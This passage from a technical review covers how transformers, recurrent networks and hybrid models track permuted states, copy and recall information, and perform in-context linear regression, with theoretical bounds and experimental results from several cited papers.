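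| Group | States | States per class | Predicted exact accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up to 8 and starting again | 8 | 1 | 100% | 98.5–99.5% |
| All permutations of three objects | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| Even permutations of four objects | 12 | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| All permutations of four objects | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| All permutations of five objects | 120 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.3–1.7% |
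| Even permutations of five objects | 60 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

For all permutations of three, four or five objects, the class is the parity. The even permutations of five objects do not divide into smaller classes of this kind, so the models did no better than chance on them.

Zhang and Li proved that for sequences of three or more elements, these classes contain all the information that a model can always recover if it ignores the order of its inputs. Such a model might still guess the exact answer slightly more often than 1/f, because some collections of inputs make certain products more likely. For random inputs, they proved that this advantage after t elements is at most

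$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{f}\Big) \sqrt{\frac{t+3}{2^{\,t+1}}}.$$

For A4 after 17 elements, the bound is 0.7 percentage points, and their calculations put the actual advantage at about 0.02.

To test whether trained models ignore order, they shuffled the inputs before each position and compared the model's predictions. In 28 models covering seven groups, predictions depended on order over a short initial stretch, where the model could still give exact answers. After that, the average difference between the two sets of predictions was between 0.001 and 0.016 bits, on a scale where completely different predictions score 1.

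This indifference to order depends on how a model is trained. One model with a different architecture, given only odd permutations as inputs, learned how permutations of four objects rearrange the three ways to split the objects into two pairs. Knowing this rearrangement narrows the 24 possible states to four, and working it out requires information about the order in which the permutations were applied.

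The architecture of these models forces an error early in some sequences. The models use rotary position codes and no start marker, so if every input so far is the same element g, attention averages identical vectors and the model gives the same output after g as after g, g. It cannot get both right unless g is the identity, just as a bracket model without a start marker cannot tell ( from ((. This limit already applies to sequences of length two. Zhang and Li tested three models trained on A4 on all 144 pairs of inputs, and the models got wrong only the 11 pairs that repeat a non-identity element, as the limit predicts.

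Why the models stop at a class is less clear. Zhang and Li examined the part of the training signal that could teach a model to distinguish members of the same class, and found that at position 40 the contributions from different examples almost completely cancelled. But altering the gradients directly did not lengthen the stretch of exact answers, so Zhang and Li leave open whether the cancellation causes the plateau.

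### Whether the two studies conflict

Li and colleagues found transformers that compose about 100 permutations exactly, while Zhang and Li found transformers that lose track after a handful. The results agree when the model and training are similar. When Zhang and Li trained Pythia-160M on three objects with the earlier study's recipe, three of four runs became associative and the fourth learned parity first.

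The parity-associative models first learn the parity for all 100 positions and only then the full permutation. Zhang and Li's smaller transformers mostly stop at the parity stage, even with much longer training. After five million updates on permutations of four objects, one of them was exact only up to position 9.

Depth is an obvious possible cause, because four layers are enough to scan only 16 inputs. Zhang and Li trained models with the Pythia-160M architecture but different numbers of layers on permutations of three objects, using eight random seeds for each depth. After 10,000 training updates, they recorded how far into the sequence the models' answers stayed exact.

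| Layers | Median length with exact answers | Limit for a scan that combines pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 7 | 15 | 128 |
| 12 | 39 | 4,096 |

Depth helps, but it is not enough on its own. The deeper models fell far short of what their layers allow, though longer training might have narrowed the gap. For five objects, Zhang and Li trained models with vectors of 256 numbers and 4, 8 or 12 layers, using 36 seeds for each depth, and none became associative.

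Width and initialization could also matter. Pythia-160M has vectors of 768 numbers, and its pretrained version tends to become associative. But no experiment changes the width from 256 to 768 while keeping the group, depth and training the same, so the cause remains uncertain.

The evidence for exact tracking of five objects is also thinner than for three. Zhang and Li tried once to rerun the published five-object code, using low-precision numbers, and accuracy stayed at chance. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, transformers trained directly on non-solvable problems failed even at the lengths they had trained on. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models also became less accurate on both solvable and non-solvable problems as sequences grew longer, and their accuracy was close to zero on the hardest problems. A transformer can learn to track five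 objects, but success seems to depend heavily on the training set-up.

Writing out the intermediate orders makes the task much easier, because each written step applies only one operation. Huang and colleagues proved that even a one-layer transformer trained with gradient descent can learn to solve problems involving non-solvable groups this way.

### Different learning stages in recurrent networks

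Recurrent networks also pass through partial answers, but often with different classes. A network that tracks only where objects A and B are can work out their new places after each shuffle, so this partial knowledge is enough to process inputs one at a time.

A scan combines summaries of separate stretches of shuffles, so each summary must record where its stretch sends the object in every place. Suppose one summary covers the first 50 shuffles and another covers the next 50, and each records only what happens to the objects in places 1 and 2 at the start of its stretch. If the first stretch moves A from place 1 to place 4, the two summaries can't be combined to locate A, because the second doesn't record where the object in place 4 goes.

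Zhang and Li proved that classes of states can be combined across stretches of input only if they come from a normal subgroup, whose left and right cosets are the same. The classes of A4 described earlier do come from a normal subgroup. Updating a class one input at a time, however, works with any subgroup.

Their two-layer recurrent networks used this freedom. With the even permutations of five objects, all six networks in the successful training set-ups went through a stage when they could place only two of the objects. This left three possible orders, so accuracy stayed near one third before rising to about 99% or more. With all permutations of five objects, one network learned to place one object, then two, then three, and its accuracy paused near 1/24, 1/6 and 1/2 before it solved the task.

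Interventions on the six networks showed that they use these classes internally. In four of them, three directions in one layer's activations were enough to represent the places of both objects, and the other two needed seven. When Zhang and Li copied only the components along these directions from one sequence into another, the network's next 50 predictions followed the copied class 90 to 99.9% of the time.

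In ordinary transformers, every class they found came from a normal subgroup, as one would expect from a network that counts or combines stretches in parallel. This observation doesn't rule out exceptions in other models. When they made a transformer partly recurrent by feeding its final activations back into its first layer at the next position, one random seed produced a stage with a non-normal subgroup.

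The same theorem also limits how the parity-associative models in the earlier study could work. In those trained on three objects, the final activations separate into parity and a division of the six orders into three pairs. The division could, for example, pair orders that have the third object in the same place. The permutations of three objects have no normal subgroup with two members, so knowing only the pair for each of two stretches isn't always enough to find the pair for the two combined. A scan in these models must therefore also use parity at each step, and patching the parity of a single stretch should change which pair the model ends up with.

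## Recurrent models and the limits of a fixed-size memory

Recurrent networks, like the ones that tracked two of five shuffled objects, carry forward a state of fixed size and update it at each token $x_t$ by a fixed rule,

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

and whatever they write later depends on earlier tokens only through $h_t$. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the input, and it can go back to any token when a question arrives.

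In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a 7-billion-parameter language model that combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, a modern type of recurrent layer. By their figures, a standard attention layer stores 512 MiB for an input of 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores 1.05 MiB for an input of any length.

### The memory bound on copying

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a fixed-size state limits copying. Suppose the state can take |S| different values and the vocabulary has D tokens. The model reads n random tokens and then has to write them out again. It receives no new information while writing, so its state at the end of the input determines the whole output. It can therefore produce at most |S| different outputs, and each is correct for only one of the $D^n$ possible strings:

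$$\Pr[\text{error}] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^n}$$

A state of b bits has $2^b$ values, so perfect copying requires

$$b \;\ge\; n \log_2 D.$$

A model whose memory is one bit too small gets at least half of all strings wrong. The argument relies on no unproven conjecture, and it holds regardless of how many weights the model has or how much computation each update takes.

Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads, and each head's state is a matrix of 96 by 192 numbers. That makes 552,960 numbers per layer, or about 8.8 million bits at 16 bits each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random token carries 16.6 bits, so a single layer has room for about 530,000 tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it would take less space. The bound therefore does not rule out a purely recurrent model with just one such layer copying an input of 64,000 tokens, which would need at most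 about an eighth of that room. The bound does not apply to Olmo Hybrid, because its attention layers keep every token.

### Failures far below the bound

Recurrent models fail on much shorter inputs. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba, a widely used recurrent model, to copy random strings of letters. Each model had about 160 million parameters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the best recurrent model needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. When trained on strings of at most 50 letters, Mamba copied those perfectly, but its accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. A string of 300 letters carries only about 1,400 bits, less than a twentieth of what 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold.

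Pretrained models showed the same weakness. Jelassi and colleagues gave Mamba models and Pythia transformers a list of names and phone numbers, then asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Seventy ten-digit numbers carry about 2,300 bits, and the names add more. Mamba was slightly better than Pythia at predicting ordinary text, so a general weakness in language modeling doesn't explain the result.

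In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues trained a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet to read a list of bits and return the bit at a given position. It was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, compared with 50% for guessing.

These models evidently have trouble storing facts in a form they can look up later. A recurrent model must select what to store before it receives the question. Jelassi and colleagues tested whether this matters by changing the order of the input. In one task, the model reads a string, then a short sequence from it, and must return what followed that sequence. After training on strings of up to 30 tokens, the recurrent models did poorly on longer ones. When the short sequence came first, they could ignore everything that did not match, and they handled the longer strings perfectly. The memory bound implies that this order is easier, but not that the other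 would be hard for strings this short.

The transformers, by contrast, seem to have copied with something like the higher-order induction head in the paper's construction. Their accuracy held up when the string repeated a sequence of up to four tokens and fell when the repeated sequence had five or more, as one would expect from a model that matches about five tokens.

### How recurrent models recall

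Much of the work on this weakness uses a task called associative recall. The model reads pairs such as A 2 C 3 F 9, then a key such as C, and must answer 3. Merrill and colleagues report that Simran Arora and colleagues attributed most of the gap in prediction error between linear recurrent networks and transformers to recall. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) uses a harder version of the task from Arora's group, in which each sequence contains several queries.

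In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism. They trained small two-layer models on 32 pairs drawn from 8,192 symbols. The pairs carry at most 832 bits, which would fit in 52 numbers of 16 bits each. With vectors of 256 numbers, attention gave the correct answer a probability of 100%. Based, which combines short convolutions with a fixed-size form of attention, reached 98.5%, Mamba 90%, DeltaNet 85%, Hyena 30% and H3 1%.

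They then changed the relevant key in the input, which made the models answer incorrectly, and restored the original activations at one position between the two layers. In the attention and Based models, restoring the activations at the value's position recovered the correct answer, because the first layer had copied the key into that position, as in an induction head. In Mamba and DeltaNet, restoring the value's position had no effect, but restoring the final query's position recovered the answer, because the first layer had already found it.

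Mamba's first layer does this in two steps. Before each recurrent update, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it. Mamba failed completely when the convolution covered only the current token, but could learn when it also covered the previous one. In nine of the ten successful models, the convolution moved information about a key to the position of the next key, so in A 2 C 3 the information about A ended up at C. The recurrent state then only had to store the pair and retrieve it. The convolution has the same role as the smeared keys that let one-layer transformers do induction.

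This mechanism depends on the task. In a second task, Arora and colleagues generated strings from a grammar, so related symbols could be any distance apart. Mamba did well on this task even without convolutions. In that case, it used two layers, storing each key at its value's position in the first and retrieving it in the second.

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) found that larger language models split retrieval between two kinds of heads. A gather head condenses a segment of text, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into a single token. A later aggregate head retrieves the information needed to answer the question from those summaries. Both transformers and state-space models learn this arrangement, but the patterns in state-space models are smoother and less clear-cut. If recall depends on certain heads, then less of the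 state is available for recall than its total size suggests.

None of these experiments found a model that failed because its state was full. The bound is a good reason to expect recurrent models to have trouble with recall, but the failures at practical sizes come from how the models write to the state and read from it.

### What the transition matrix decides

Recurrent models ought to be good at tracking a changing situation, since that is what a state is for. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba turn out to share the transformer's limits here. Their updates are linear in the state, and expanding the update shows how each past input contributes:

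$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \big(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\big)\, B_j x_j$$

The transition matrices $A_t$ carry the state from one token to the next. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) showed that the difficulty of computing the product of these matrices determines what the layer can do.

S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so the product is a power of that matrix. Mamba's matrices depend on the input but are diagonal, so their product can be computed by multiplying each diagonal entry separately. Threshold circuits of constant depth can compute both products. With a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, S4 and Mamba are therefore limited to TC0, and unless TC0 equals NC1, they cannot track five shuffled objects in arbitrarily long sequences.

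A diagonal matrix cannot swap two entries of the state, because it can only rescale each entry in place. The result of several shuffles can also depend on their order, while the product of diagonal matrices does not. If $A_t$ can be any matrix that depends on the input, one layer is enough, because the model can represent each shuffle by the matrix that performs it.

To test this, Merrill and colleagues trained models on three groups of 60 elements each and recorded how many layers they needed for sequences of up to about 20. For the group of even permutations of five objects, an ordinary recurrent network and a version of S4 with unrestricted matrices needed only one layer, while S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. But S4, Mamba and transformers also needed more layers for a solvable group in which order matters, even though that problem is in TC0. The theorem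 does not explain the result for the solvable group, and the result for the even permutations looks so similar that it may have the same cause.

### Negative eigenvalues

A full matrix for every token is expensive, so newer designs restrict its form. DeltaNet uses

$$A_t = I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^{\top},$$

where $k_t$ is a vector of length one. This matrix multiplies the part of the state along $k_t$ by $1 - \beta_t$ and leaves the rest alone. Such multipliers are called eigenvalues. The original design keeps $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, so it can only shrink or erase that part. Allowing values up to 2 makes the eigenvalue negative, which lets the layer flip it. With $k_t = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the two settings give

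$$\beta_t = 1:\; \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta_t = 2:\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first replaces two entries with their average and loses track of which was which. The second swaps them.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) used this theory to decide what to look for inside a trained model. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, they trained models with 280 million parameters on short programs that shuffle five variables and occasionally print one. Only the DeltaNet with the extended range learned the task reliably, and it stayed accurate on programs twice as long as those in training. To swap variables this way, some head must set β close to 2. Only one head in the network, in layer 12, did so consistently. Restricting β to the original range in that head sharply reduced accuracy, while doing the same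 to any other single head in the layer had no effect.

The impossibility result for the original range is less secure because its proof assumes exact arithmetic. Grazzi and colleagues had proved that a linear recurrent network without negative eigenvalues cannot compute parity. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* presents a DeltaNet with no negative eigenvalues that recognizes whether a string of a's has even length by exploiting how computers round numbers. In the paper's experiments, models without negative eigenvalues learned solvable tracking problems and generalized to sequences 250 times as long as those in training.

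### Why linear updates run in parallel

Designers prefer linear updates because these allow training on a whole sequence at once. Two linear updates in a row are equivalent to one linear update of the same size, so an associative scan can combine them in parallel. Nonlinear updates generally can't be combined this compactly.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this difference in terms of circuits. It shows that every linear recurrent network can solve only problems in PNC1, a class slightly above NC1. PNC1 contains the problems a circuit can solve by adding and multiplying for about log n levels and then checking whether the result is positive.

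| Update | Example | Complexity | Tracks five shuffled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same matrix each time | S4 | Within TC0 | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Linear, diagonal matrix | Mamba | Within TC0 | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Linear, rearrangement and rescaling | PD-SSM | NC1-complete | Yes |
| Linear, diagonal matrix plus a simple correction | DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1-complete | Yes |
| Nonlinear, logarithmic precision | Classical recurrent networks | LOGSPACE-complete | Yes |

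The row for DeltaNet assumes no limit on β. Since DeltaNet applies only a simple matrix at each token, the proof uses three layers to break more complicated matrices into simple ones and a fourth to multiply them.

For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is between 16 and 20, and circuits for linear networks need a depth of at most about three times log n. The shallowest known circuits for nonlinear networks have depth proportional to the square of log n, which is 256 to 400. Nobody has proved that shallower ones are impossible.

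Nonlinear networks have to process their input sequentially, but they should be able to solve more problems. Merrill and colleagues trained models to follow paths in graphs whose edges appear in order, a LOGSPACE-complete problem. Every architecture did well on graphs with up to 100 nodes, but only the nonlinear network remained nearly perfect with up to 300. On multiplying long sequences of 3-by-3 matrices, which is PNC1-complete, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 performed about as well as the nonlinear network, while transformers and Mamba did worse. The complexity classes predicted which models would generalize to longer inputs but not, on the graph task, how accurate they would be at the training lengths.

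### Hybrid models

Attention is good at recall and some recurrent layers are good at tracking state, so the natural design uses both. In Olmo Hybrid, three Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues precede each attention layer. Merrill and colleagues proved that such a model can do things that neither component can do alone. In their example, a program defines a list of bits and five variables that hold positions in the list. It then swaps the variables' values many times, and the model must output the bit at the position the first variable now holds. For long enough inputs, a recurrent network cannot store the list and, if TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer cannot follow the swaps.

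A hybrid could solve this by following the swaps first and then looking up the bit, or by looking up all five bits first and then swapping those. The proof covers both methods, and accuracy cannot show which one a trained model uses. A probe on the recurrent state could tell them apart, since the state would contain five places if the model follows the swaps first and five bits if it looks up the bits first.

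Small trained models matched the prediction. The hybrid was essentially perfect with up to 128 swaps and 128 bits, and both pure architectures got worse as the task grew. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy at the largest size was 57%, barely above chance. This is good evidence that the recurrent layers do the tracking.

At full scale, the hybrid needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3, the comparable transformer, to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On a retrieval test with inputs of 64,000 tokens, it scored 77%, compared with 71% for Olmo 3 adapted to long inputs in the same way. Merrill and colleagues argue that greater expressivity explains the faster learning, because a more expressive model can learn more of the small tasks that text contains. That is plausible, but the recurrent layers also replaced attention layers limited to the last 4,096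 tokens, so the hybrid may do better on long inputs simply because more of its layers can carry information that far.

In tests of tracking itself, expressivity largely predicted what hybrids could learn when trained directly on the task, but not what they picked up from ordinary text. The hierarchy benchmark asks models to pick the correct final values of several variables from five options. Hybrids with 275 million parameters that trained directly on its hardest problems, which involve swaps, learned them at the training lengths, and those with negative eigenvalues generalized further than those without. But the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo hybrid did no better than chance on those problems at any length, even with only eight updates, and neither did the pretrained transformer.

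Ordinary code may give models too little practice. Siems and colleagues point out that it rarely shows every change to a variable, since a program may branch on a random number or a hidden input. A model then has to keep a probability for each possible state. When a print statement rules some states out, a linear update can set their probabilities to zero, but it cannot divide the others by their new total, because division is not linear. If a program repeatedly swaps two variables at random and then prints one, the total probability halves each round. After 25 rounds, it is too small for a 16-bit half-precision number to represent. This limit would affect even a model that had learned to track swaps perfectly, but it does not explain the hybrid's failure on the benchmark, where all updates are visible.

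## In-context regression: whether transformers run gradient descent

Each in-context regression prompt has its own rule, which the model must work out from examples in the prompt. In the tasks so far, the rule was the same across prompts. For example, a model learned how to compose shuffles during training, and the prompt supplied only the shuffles.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg and colleagues, 2022) set up the standard experiment. Each prompt has its own hidden vector $w$ of 20 random numbers. The model reads inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each followed by its output $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and predicts the output for a new input. The textbook solution is least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error and needs 20 examples to find $w$ exactly. A trained transformer came close, with an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. A model trained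 on only 10,000 different vectors did about as well, although the best of those vectors would have given an error of around 0.5, so it was not just recalling vectors from training.

The model's weights don't change while it reads the prompt, so whatever fits the hidden vector must happen in its activations.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

Gradient descent starts from a guess W, usually zero, and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. With N examples and a learning rate η, one step changes W by

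$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, x_i^{\top}, \qquad r_i = y_i - W x_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the part of the i-th output that W does not yet explain.

In 2022, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, showed that a single attention head can do this. Their head uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, and each token holds both an input and its output. Starting from W = 0, the prediction for a new input $x_q$ after one step is

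$$\hat{y} = \Delta W\, x_q = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_q).$$

A linear attention head computes this if its query is $x_q$, its keys are the $x_i$ and its values are the $y_i$. The same head also replaces each $y_i$ in the examples with $y_i - \Delta W x_i$, the part still unexplained after the step, so the next layer can take the next step.

Suppose w = (2, 1), and the prompt contains the input (1, 0) with output 2 and the input (0, 1) with output 1. With η = 1, the first layer gives ΔW = (1, 0.5). For the new input (1, 1), it predicts 1.5, while the correct answer is 3. The unexplained parts of the two prompt outputs are now 1 and 0.5. A second identical layer adds 0.75 and a third adds 0.375, which brings the prediction to 2.625.

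*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar idea at about the same time. Its construction uses several layers, including feed-forward blocks, for each gradient step. The paper also covers an exact solution method. Small trained models behaved like gradient descent and larger ones like least squares.

### From a construction to a hypothesis

Going beyond their proof, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that transformers learn from a prompt by gradient descent on an error computed from that prompt. To test this, they examined the weights of trained transformers.

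There is very good evidence that a single linear attention layer learns to run gradient descent. When one was trained on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each, its weights matched the construction after a simple rescaling, and averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that no single layer of linear attention can do better than one gradient step, which explains this agreement.

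In another experiment, inputs and outputs occupied separate tokens, as they would in text. A two-layer model matched one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer became sensitive to the neighboring token, which suggests that it joined each input to its output, much as a previous-token head prepares the keys for an induction head.

Deeper models fitted less well. Linear attention models with two and five layers did better than two and five steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they called GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs:

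$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^{\top})\, x_j$$

Here X is the matrix whose columns are the example inputs. Matching the five-layer model required tuning ten numbers, a learning rate and a γ for each layer. Averaging the model's weights with those of the construction increased the error. With softmax and layer normalization, the match was even looser.

### Speed as evidence about mechanism

Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S = X X^{\top}$, measures this imbalance. In the example above, κ is 1. If the first input were (10, 0) instead of (1, 0), κ would be 100, and the learning rate would have to stay below 0.04 to keep the error in the first direction from growing. The error in the second direction would then shrink by less than 2% per step, so removing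 99% of it would take more than 200 steps.

Iterative Newton's method avoids this by building up an approximation M to the inverse of S:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

If S is a single number s, each iteration squares the error, since $1 - sM_{k+1} = (1 - sM_k)^2$. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001. The number of steps needed to reach an error ε grows as follows.

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
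| Gradient descent | κ log(1/ε) |
| Conjugate gradient | √κ log(1/ε) |
| Iterative Newton | log κ + log log(1/ε) |

A network that takes one gradient step per layer is subject to the first limit. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used this limit to test the gradient-descent hypothesis. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, with softmax attention and feed-forward blocks, on the 20-number task with up to 40 examples. They then froze the model and trained a separate output layer on each layer's activations, which gave them 12 predictions per prompt. For each layer, they found the number of steps at which an algorithm's errors were most similar to the model's, measuring similarity on a scale where 1 means the errors are proportional.

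| Layer | Newton iterations (similarity) | Conjugate gradient steps (similarity) | Gradient steps (similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (0.923) | 2 (0.923) | 50 (0.831) |
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 7 (0.957) | 50 (0.946) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | 12 to 18 (0.982) | about 200 (0.974) |
| 8 | 16 to 19 (0.988) | 24 to 34 (0.990) | 400 or more (0.982) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 37 or more (0.994) | 900 or more (0.986) |

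Each middle layer makes about as much progress as three Newton iterations, while the matching number of gradient steps runs into the hundreds. The comparison included gradient descent only at 1, 50, 100 steps and so on. These prompts are harder than they look because, although the inputs vary equally in all directions on average, 20 random examples of 20 numbers typically give S a condition number in the thousands.

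A second experiment stretched half of the input directions so that the inputs' covariance had a condition number of 100. The directions changed with every prompt, so the model could not learn a fixed correction. The model still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to match it. This rules out a mechanism in which each of the 12 layers takes one ordinary gradient step.

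### Whether matching errors identifies an algorithm

Fu and colleagues say that these results do not show that the model runs Newton's method. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, also matched the layers at a steady rate.

The measurements also fit conjugate gradient, which matches each layer in the table at least as closely as Newton does. The argument against conjugate gradient is that its number of steps per layer roughly doubles from one layer to the next. That counts as evidence only if every layer does about the same amount of work, which is plausible for an iterative algorithm but which nobody checked inside the model. The retrained output layers add some doubt because, like any probe, they may extract a better prediction than the model itself uses at that depth.

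Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. Three layers set up the problem and five read out the answer, so a 12-layer model built this way would complete only four iterations. The trained model matched about 20, so it must do something more efficient than the construction, even if its outputs resemble those of Newton's method.

### What depth rules out

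Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues used the speed limits to prove theorems about layers in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024). Suppose we multiply every example input and output by the same number c. The hidden vector w stays the same, so the correct prediction does too. But at c = 0 the examples contain no information, and the network outputs zero. So as c² increases from 0 to κ, the output has to rise from zero to the correct prediction by c² = 1 and then stay there.

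In a linear attention network, the output is a polynomial in c. If the layers leave the inputs unchanged, as in plain gradient descent, each layer raises the degree by only two. A polynomial that stays nearly flat over such a wide range needs a high degree, so the network needs a number of layers proportional to √κ. If the layers can also change the inputs, the degree can triple with each layer, because attention multiplies three copies of its input. The number of layers needed then falls to the order of log κ. Constructions match both bounds, and the proofs also cover attention with a ReLU in place of the softmax.

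With 12 layers and κ = 100, gradient descent with the best fixed learning rate would leave up to 79% of the initial error. With the best choice of a different rate for each layer, it would still leave up to 18%. A model that does much better than this on all such inputs must either transform the inputs or use operations outside the theorem, such as softmax.

Layer normalization is another such operation because it divides, which no polynomial can do exactly. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that gradient descent suits attention because it needs only products and sums, repeating them to approximate the division in the exact least-squares formula. The paper instead uses layer normalization to compute the formula directly.

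Even where the bounds apply, the training data affects whether extra depth is useful. If the inputs have the same covariance in every prompt, the weights can store a fixed correction for it. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, found that in this case depth helps only when the prompt is short. When the covariance changes between prompts, depth helps however many examples the prompt contains. Experiments that use convergence speed to identify a mechanism therefore need to vary the covariance, as Fu and colleagues did in their second test.

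### The update rule in the weights

GD++ changes the inputs, so the √κ limit does not apply to it. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov and colleagues, 2024) proved that it needs only about log κ + log log(1/ε) steps, the same as Newton's method. Later researchers proposed Newton's method in place of gradient descent, but the mechanism that von Oswald and colleagues had already found in deep linear models is equally fast.

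Its speed comes from the change to the inputs. Suppose γ is 1/(3λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of S, recalculated at each layer. The inputs then shrink by a third along directions with large variation and hardly change along those with small variation. If the condition number κ starts at 100, it falls to about 45, 20, 9, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4 and 1.07 over seven layers. The problem is then so well conditioned that a single gradient step nearly solves it.

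In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) found this rule by reading the weights. They trained linear attention models to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They could set small weights to zero and make similar ones equal without losing accuracy, and one head per layer was enough. The weight products then became nearly diagonal, with only three numbers varying between layers. Those numbers define an update that reproduced the model's activations layer by layer, with a relative squared error below 0.0006.

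This is much better evidence than similar error curves because it specifies what each part of the network computes and checks the intermediate results, but it applies only to linear attention. Lutz and colleagues argue that the rule is closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent, since it mostly improves the conditioning of the inputs and nobody trained the model to maintain an estimate of w. Von Oswald and colleagues had described the same update as gradient descent with a correction for curvature. Both descriptions fit the equations, so the disagreement here is about what to call the algorithm.

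### Tests outside the training range

A model that runs a general algorithm can still fail on unfamiliar problems, depending on how they differ from the training problems. Even gradient descent fails on larger inputs if its learning rate was tuned for smaller ones. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that a multilayer linear transformer can have the lowest possible training error and still fail badly after a tiny change in the distribution of input covariances. Models that reuse the same layer are provably more robust. Failure after a change in the inputs is therefore only weak evidence that a model isn't running an iterative algorithm.

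Changing only the outputs is a better test. Gradient descent and Newton's method both give predictions proportional to the example outputs, so doubling those outputs doubles the predictions and their errors. When *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) kept the inputs' spectrum fixed and changed the distribution of the outputs, a 12-layer transformer became much less accurate, but gradient descent did not. This is evidence against ordinary transformers running either method exactly.

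A transformer may have learned an approximation that works only for familiar prompts, and the range of prompts it handles depends on training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained models on regression tasks whose hidden vectors came from part of a sphere. Models trained on a small part worked only on vectors from that part, while those trained on a large enough part worked over the whole sphere. The latter had errors close to those of least squares, though not exactly zero once the examples determined the answer.

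### Pretrained language models

All of these models were trained only on regression prompts. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the results are weak evidence about language models, which learn to use examples as a by-product of predicting text. In their view, researchers had shown that some weights make a transformer run gradient descent, and then treated this as true of all pretrained models.

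They compared putting one to eight examples of a text classification task in Llama 7B's prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. The two methods favored different next tokens, and the difference was larger than that caused by reordering the examples in the prompt. Prompting generally worked better. On sorting news stories by topic, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

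Llama's predictions also depended strongly on the order of the examples, even more than those of fine-tuning methods that can process examples one at a time. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, so it can't be exactly equivalent to what Llama does. The two could still be approximately equivalent, because the causal mask keeps a language model from treating all the examples alike.

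Some of the other objections are weaker. Shen and colleagues calculated that the construction would need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, and Llama's are far denser. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only the products of certain matrices have to match, and the matrices for the same computation look dense if the model stores inputs and outputs along different directions. Fine-tuning is also an imperfect comparison. In the construction, the small model being trained exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate it by fine-tuning the value matrix of a single layer, and acknowledge that they could not search every possible sub-model. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

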